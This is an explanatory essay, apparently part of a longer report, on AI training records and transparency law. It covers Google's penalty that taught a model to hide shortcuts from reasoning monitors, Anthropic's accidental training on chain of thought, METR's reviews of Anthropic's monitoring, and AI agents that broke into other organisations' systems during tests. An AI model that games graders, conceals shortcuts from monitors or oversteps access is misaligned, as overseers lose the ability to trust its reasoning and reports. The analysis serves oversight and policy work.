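A company can change a prompt in minutes, but a behaviour learned in training is in the weights, and its cause may lie in a run that ended months earlier. Google described such a cause in October 2026, when it released Gemini 4 Argon. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) explains that Google had accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to a model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). To estimate the effect of training on written reasoning, Google analysed a small existing run that was not part of any production model, so the figures do not measure any effect on Argon.

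The mechanism depends on how developers train models to solve problems. The model writes out its reasoning and then an answer. A grader, often another program, scores the attempt, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more common. Models often learn shortcuts, such as writing the expected test results into a program instead of solving the problem, so developers penalise attempts in which the grader detects a shortcut.

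In this invented example, passing the tests earns 1 point and a detected shortcut costs 1 point. An honest attempt passes 40% of the time and a shortcut always passes. The grader catches 30% of shortcuts from the answer alone, but 90% if it can also read reasoning that describes them. The average scores are:

| Attempt | Grader sees only the answer | Grader also sees the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
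| Honest | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Shortcut, described in the reasoning | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Shortcut, not described | 0.7 | 0.7 |

If the grader is given only the answer, describing the shortcut doesn't affect the score. If it is also given the reasoning, describing the shortcut lowers the score by 0.6 points, while taking it without saying so carries no extra penalty. Training then favours undisclosed shortcuts, even though nobody intended that and the model need not be planning to deceive anyone.

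Google's figures fit this pattern. The model discussed shortcuts less openly, with hacking-related terms appearing 61% less often in its reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the 26% reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the unmentioned ones increased from about 11 to about 46. Anyone monitoring only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was becoming more honest.

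In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden from the grader, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the misapplied penalty caused the drop, though it comes from a single pair of runs. Google uses the example to explain why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

### Why the code and the weights would not show it

The code that runs a finished model is the same whatever its developer rewarded in training, so an auditor who read it would learn nothing about this error. With the weights, the auditor could give the model programming problems, compare its solutions with its reasoning, and discover that it often hid shortcuts, but not why it hid them.

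Other training choices can produce the same symptom. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes experiments that trained open models with a KL penalty, a common setting that deducts points as a model's word choices move away from those of the model before this training. The models learned to cheat while writing as if they were really solving the problem. One plausible reason is that the original model seldom wrote about cheating, so writing about it lost points. An auditor who found silent shortcuts in a model could not tell from that alone which of the two settings was responsible.

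Testing can also miss a property until someone builds a test for it. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro has unusually strong control over what it writes in its reasoning, which people did not know at its release because the benchmark for it came later. The score still does not show how the model acquired that ability.

A record of the reward settings could answer the question directly. In simplified form, the relevant line might be:

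shortcut penalty applies to: reasoning and answer

The intended setting would have been "answer only". A reader would need to know why the difference matters but would not need to inspect any weights.

However, settings record what engineers intended, and an error can enter later, for example if a program passes the wrong text to the grader. An investigator would then need logs of what the grader actually received. New Jersey's calibration certificates had the same weakness, since they recorded a thermometer check that a sergeant had skipped.

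Logs would also help with errors that affect only part of a run. Anthropic accidentally trained Claude Mythos Preview against its written reasoning in about 8% of training episodes, and this was at least the company's second such accident, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* ("CoT" is short for chain of thought, the written reasoning). If the affected episodes were spread evenly, the chance that a random sample of 50 logs would include at least one is:

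1 − 0.92⁵⁰ ≈ 98%

A reviewer could probably detect the problem by reading a small sample, as long as the logs showed what the grader saw. Redwood Research argues that such accidents make a model's reasoning less reliable evidence of whether it intends to misbehave. That makes the logs more important, because the reasoning is one of the first things an investigator would otherwise consult.

### What fuller training records allow

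A few developers publish much more. Olmo 3, an open model from the research institute Ai2, comes with thorough documentation and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at different points in training. In December 2026 a student on an AI safety course used them to test whether one stage of training had made the model care about pleasing its grader instead of doing the task (*vigji (2026), in Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*). The stage was reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Apollo Research, which tests AI models, and OpenAI had designed the method, which works like this:

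1. Take checkpoints from before and after the stage.
2. Train each on invented documents about what its grader likes and what another authority, such as users or the law, likes.
3. Measure which of the two each model tries to please, and whether the later checkpoint favours the grader more.

The student did not find the effect in Olmo. One course project on one model does not refute the original result. The comparison required a copy of the model from before the suspected cause, so nobody could have attempted it with only the final weights. The student also published the code, the documents and every test output, so others can check the work.

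The records that explained these failures were short and readable, as they had been for FST's hidden function and Massachusetts's failed calibrations. A judge ordered New York's laboratory to hand over its code, and defendants in Massachusetts obtained the missing worksheets through a public records request. Google, by contrast, chose to describe its own training error and selected both the run and the figures. An outsider could hardly have requested the record of a small internal run without knowing it existed. Reporting such errors also invites criticism, like Redwood Research's of Anthropic, that a company can avoid by saying nothing.

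Selective disclosure can leave out the record that would settle a dispute. To check Musk's claim that "garbage" in the foundation model caused Grok's behaviour, an investigator would need to know what xAI had trained the model on. Stanford's CRFM, a centre that scores AI developers on what they disclose, gave xAI zero in its *xAI Transparency Report* for identifying which data from its own products and services it had used in training.

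## What transparency laws make developers disclose

Google chose to describe its training error, and xAI chose which prompts to publish. Lawmakers in Europe and several American states have begun to require such disclosures. Most of the information goes to regulators, who must keep much of it secret, while the public gets summaries. The new AI laws give very little information to people harmed by a system, although older data protection and public records laws sometimes help them.

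### The EU AI Act

The AI Act has one set of rules for general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, and another for "high-risk" systems, which organisations use for purposes such as policing or deciding on welfare benefits. *Article 53*, on the European Commission's website, lists what the developer of a general-purpose model has to produce:

| What the developer produces | Who can see it |
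|---|---|
| Technical documentation, including how it trained and tested the model | The AI Office (the Commission's enforcement body) and national authorities, on request |
| An account of the model's capabilities and limits | Companies that build the model into their own products |
| A policy for complying with copyright law | The article names no reader |
| A "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content | Everyone |

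The public summary could help in some disputes because the Commission's template includes an item on data from users of the developer's own services, on which Stanford's CRFM gave xAI zero. But the summary covers training content and leaves out settings, such as a penalty that mistakenly reached a model's written reasoning, as Google's did. That penalty would belong in the technical documentation, but a developer that had not noticed the mistake would describe the setting it had intended.

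Developers of open models are exempt from the first two duties in the table if they publish the weights and basic information about them, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The exemption makes sense to the extent that outsiders can test an open model without permission. But weights contain no record of how the developer produced them, so authorities may have less evidence about the cause of a fault in an exempt open model than in a closed one.

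#### Access for the authorities

The European Commission's text of *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model itself if the developer's written answers are insufficient or if the office wants to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), that access may include the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the means to inspect and alter the model's state while it runs. The Commission may ask for every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. It can also make the developer switch off logging so that the company cannot watch what the evaluators do.

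These terms are much better than those in *Pickett*, which let experts search TrueAllele's code but did not provide for running it. Experts under the regulation have a similar duty to keep what they learn confidential, and the Commission may not reveal business secrets from its proceedings. If the Commission moves towards a fine, the developer can see the evidence in the file, and its outside lawyers and experts can usually read it without redactions. The regulation gives no such right to people the model has harmed.

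National authorities check high-risk systems. *Article 74* of the Act gives them full access to the documentation and to the data the developer used for training and testing. They can get the source code only if they need it to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and only after testing and auditing have been exhausted or have proved insufficient.

This order suits a case like FST's, where a test result gave the first sign of trouble and the code explained it. It suits the Alcotest's buffer overflow less well, because ordinary tests did not reveal it. An authority could argue that no amount of testing covers rare conditions, but a developer could reply that the tests had found nothing. Some defendants who asked for breathalyzer code faced a similar problem, because they needed the code to find the evidence that would justify disclosing it.

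Even if the forensic disputes had arisen in Europe, the Act would not cover every program involved. Its definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, and breathalyzers probably fall into that category. Rotterdam's welfare model would count as high-risk, but probabilistic genotyping is harder to classify.

The high-risk rules, due in August 2026, are also late because an amending law, which Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) dates to 8 July, postponed them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new start date for duties on systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses, and Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until those dates, an authority that obtained source code would have no binding requirements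 to check it against.

#### Enforcement in 2026

The European Commission gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or require it to withdraw or recall a model. In a published answer about these powers, the Commission says its first choice is to use informal "compliance dialogues". Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that developers face fines for incomplete or misleading replies to formal requests.

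The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. These channels could matter a good deal, because regulators usually need someone to tell them what to investigate.

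Two of the recipients are OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests that summer. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient, according to the Euronews report that Constantin (2026) summarises in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

These incidents expose a gap in the Act. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the law covers a model that escapes during testing. Huxiu's legal commentary *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) traces the gap to the Act's definitions. The Act excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market, and a company becomes a "provider" by placing a model on the market. Regardless of what a model does in the laboratory,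 it may therefore fall outside the rules if the company never places it on the market.

Developers must notify the Commission once they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, so at least one duty begins before release. This helps more with models intended for release than with experiments. Google measured the effect of its misapplied penalty on a small run that was not part of any production model, and a company could plausibly argue that the Act does not require it to document such a run.

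### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and summarise their assessments when they release a new model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to that office within 15 days.

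A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties for a violation, including a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. The record-keeping requirement may prove as useful as the published text, since investigators in both breathalyzer calibration scandals relied on surviving files.

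New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it requires developers above the $500 million threshold to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the same time, adds annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes this in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first such requirement in any state.

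State lawmakers have partly avoided the European gap. As Huxiu notes, California counts retraining towards the total of operations, and Illinois names development as well as deployment. But the main disclosure duties still begin at deployment, so the laws cover training mostly through assessments of internal use and, in Illinois, audits.

A larger limitation is that these laws are about catastrophic harm. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A model that wrongly flagged thousands of welfare recipients for investigation would not qualify, because the harm would fall on one household at a time. Neither would a faulty likelihood ratio that sent an innocent person to prison. The law also doesn't require anyone to disclose source code, weights or training data.

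### Proposals in Congress

By early December 2026 Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI before it, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ mainly in who would examine the models:

| Proposal | Who would examine models | Main feature |
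|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Approval required before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding standards, and liability for a model's unintended actions |

The liability clause in the SAFE AI Act is the only item in the table that could help an injured person. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, and an injured person who sued could presumably demand internal records. Most of the draft bill's measures would take effect after 18 months. All three bills concern the most advanced models, so unlike draft Rule 707, they would do little for a defendant facing AI evidence in court.

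The White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, Hashim and colleagues report. In a September letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI (2026), one of the signatories, a coalition of advocacy groups had argued that voluntary steps of this kind would not be enough and asked for mandatory, independent audits and binding government standards. The forensic record supports their call for binding standards. New Jersey's court declined to impose any on the Alcotest's code, so reviewers could not keep the results out of evidence on the grounds that the code was badly written, even though they agreed that it was.

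### What affected people can demand in Europe

Two rulings from 2025 gave people outside government stronger rights than the AI Act does. One concerns BOSCO, a Spanish government program that decides who gets a discount on electricity bills. Civio, a foundation that campaigns for open government, asked for the program's source code in 2018. The ministry refused, and lower courts accepted that disclosure would endanger intellectual property and public security. In September 2025 Spain's Supreme Court reversed them and ordered the ministry to give Civio access. It reasoned that citizens need to be able to check software the state uses to decide on their rights.

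Civio had already discovered without the code that BOSCO was turning away people entitled to the discount, and reported this in 2019. The code should help show which rule is responsible and whether other applicants are affected, much as FST's code did. The ruling guides Spanish courts in later disputes over public software, but did not itself reopen anyone's application.

The decision has two limits outside Spain's public sector. First, Civio could use a public-records law because the government had the program, whereas Georgia's prosecutors did not have TrueAllele's code to hand over. Second, people wrote BOSCO's rules as code, but Rotterdam's welfare model consisted of 500 decision trees produced by training. A similar order for that model would have revealed how the city trained and ran it, but not the trees, unless the court had treated the trained model as part of the program.

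The other ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, came from the EU Court of Justice in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment suggested the customer could not pay. EU data protection law entitles people in this position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court held that they must get an intelligible explanation of how the company actually used their data. Neither a complex formula nor a list of every step in the calculation meets this standard.

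An invented example shows why. Suppose that a lender uses this rule and refuses anyone with a score below 50:

score = 30 + 2 × years at current address − 15 × missed payments

An applicant who has lived at the same address for ten years scores 35 and is refused. She cannot tell from the formula that the lender has one missed payment on file. If the lender explains that she would have scored 50 without it, she can check whether she ever missed a payment. The court suggested this kind of explanation, in which the company describes how far different data would have changed the result.

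The same approach would have helped defendants in New York. They would have learned more from a list of the loci that FST dropped from a sample, with the likelihood ratio recalculated to include them, than from a general description of the algorithm. However, such an explanation is only as good as the developer's understanding of its own system, so a laboratory unaware of a fault could not have explained its effect.

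The court also ruled that a company claiming a trade secret must give the disputed information to a regulator or a judge, who decides how much the person requesting it may see. National law cannot automatically put trade secrecy ahead of disclosure. Wexler proposed a similar approach for American criminal cases.

### Trade agreements

Some trade agreements restrict when governments may demand source code. The United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement, in force since 2020, forbids a member to require source code, or an algorithm expressed in it, as a condition for importing, selling or using software from another member. An exception lets regulators and courts order disclosure for a specific investigation, inspection or proceeding, if they protect the code against unauthorised release. The rule also does not cover government purchasing, so a police laboratory could still require the code before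 buying a program.

The clause would not have stopped the court orders for FST, the Alcotest or TrueAllele, and none of their developers was a foreign company from a member country. It could affect a law requiring every vendor to deposit its code with a regulator before sale, because an exception for specific investigations may not cover such a law. Requiring deposit would help most with rare faults that nobody yet suspects.

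The CPTPP, a Pacific trade agreement, has a narrower ban that applies only to mass-market software. The EU's agreements with Japan and the United Kingdom contain similar bans with their own exceptions. In 2023 the United States withdrew its support for a source-code clause in talks at the World Trade Organization, partly to leave room for regulating technology companies. How these clauses apply to neural models is unsettled. The North American agreement defines an algorithm as "a defined sequence of steps", which fits the code that runs a model better than its weights.

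### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has let an outside organisation see more than it publishes, which allows a comparison of the two levels of access. In August 2026 the company published a redacted version of its *Risk Report* (2026), a long report on the dangers of its models. The public version includes a detailed appendix on how the company monitors its own use of them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, then reviewed the internal version.

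Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was probably low. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to the company's safeguards. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of the report led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the public version would therefore have been too confident in the monitoring.

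In a partial parallel, experts in Massachusetts judged breathalyzers without seeing most of the failed calibrations. Anthropic, by contrast, gave METR the examples and let it publish that they mattered. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions. The reviewers still saw only a report the company had written, not the underlying logs, so they could not tell whether the internal version was complete either.

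METR had much greater access to the evidence for two further reviews, published in November. One of them, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), drew on extensive non-public data. In it, METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought the models of mid-July might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that automates research.

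METR had better access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted the report more heavily. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that the information could speed up competing developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that redactions had occurred, and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. The code reviewers in *Ellis* and *Caneiro* would have been far more useful to later courts if their agreements had clearly allowed them to do the same.

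Readers still have to trust METR's judgment, and METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Other experts might have reached different conclusions, which is a reason to let more than one group see it.

SE Gyges (2026) doubts that METR can do the job at all. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, which appeared before these reviews, argues that METR has too few staff and too many personal ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. The worry about ties looks weaker now that METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic on two important points. The objection about authority remains strong, because Anthropic controls both METR's access and the redactions.

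The EU's rules for independent experts partly address that objection. The Commission chooses the experts and must consider any contracts they have had with the developer in at least the previous 12 months. METR's recent work for Anthropic would presumably count against it if the Commission needed an expert to evaluate Claude. But few people outside the companies know how to do this work, and excluding everyone with such experience would leave even fewer to choose from.

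### The duties applied to the forensic errors

None of these laws governed the DNA programs or breathalyzers in the American cases. The errors are still useful test cases, because people eventually found out what had gone wrong. The table asks whether each kind of duty, if it had applied, would have brought three of them to light:

| Duty | FST's dropped loci | Alcotest's buffer overflow | Calibration failures |
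|---|---|---|---|
| Published summary or safety framework | No | No | No |
| Documentation on request | Only if the laboratory had recorded the rule | No | Massachusetts, if complete; not New Jersey |
| Testing by a regulator or auditor | Yes, with the older figures to compare | Only with unusual tests | Possibly, by checking devices against a known standard |
| Access to source code | Yes | Yes | No |
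| Incident reports | Only after someone recognised a problem | Only after someone found it | Only if staff admitted it |

Published summaries are the weakest form of disclosure because developers write them from what they already know and consider important. New York's laboratory sincerely maintained that its change to FST had not affected the method, so it would probably have left the rule out of a summary too. Documentation is somewhat better because a duty to keep it up to date, like the one in Article 53, would have made the omission a violation, and someone would have had to account for it once it was discovered.

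Testing is much stronger, but a rare fault can escape it. In South Australia, 15 of about 17,000 STRmix calculations met the conditions for the Queensland fault. If an evaluator had run 1,000 typical samples, the chance of including at least one affected calculation would have been:

1 − (1 − 15/17,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 59%

The evaluator would also have needed to notice that the ratio was wrong. Regulators can improve these odds by testing unusual inputs, and reading the code is a good way to choose them. The EU's power to demand both a running model and its source code is therefore more useful than the power to demand only one.

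Calibration failures call for a different kind of check. An auditor with an independent thermometer might have caught the New Jersey sergeant's omission, and one with training logs might catch an error like Google's. The EU's implementing regulation could support a demand for such logs, since it allows the same access that the developer's own employees have. Illinois's audits would miss any error that a company's published framework does not cover if the auditors only check whether the company followed that framework.

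Whistleblower protection might have helped in Massachusetts, where several people in the breath-testing office knew it was withholding failed worksheets and could have reported it. Such protection would not have exposed the buffer overflow, because nobody knew about it.

### Secrecy, security and cost

Developers object to wider disclosure for reasons similar to those raised in the TrueAllele cases. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The company instead offers evaluators access like that of its employees.

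Commercial secrecy is a fair reason to withhold a training method, but a weak one for withholding the fact that a fault exists. Google described how a penalty had reached the wrong text, and how much hidden shortcuts increased, without publishing the code that trains its models. An evaluator could usually do the same. Disclosure is harder when the evidence itself is secret, as it seems to have been in METR's assessment of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. A regulator with its own access to the evidence could check the conclusion, even if the public could not.

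Theft is a more serious risk for weights than for most source code, because a stolen copy lets the thief run the model without the company's safeguards. Evaluators can avoid most of the risk by working on the developer's machines. But the Commission can have logging switched off, which makes the risk harder to avoid because a company would also use logs to detect theft. A company that can read the logs, however, can learn which behaviours the evaluators are testing and prepare for the next round. The Commission could solve this by keeping the logs itself and releasing them only if it suspects a breach.

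Cost matters less for the companies these laws cover than it did for forensic vendors. Even if an audit cost $5 million, that would be 1% of annual revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold. Independent verification and validation would be a much heavier burden for a company the size of Cybergenetics. Lawmakers who wanted to extend audits to forensic software would probably need to split the expense among the police laboratories that buy it. Auditing each version once would still be cheaper than paying experts to repeat the work in every prosecution, provided defendants could read the results.
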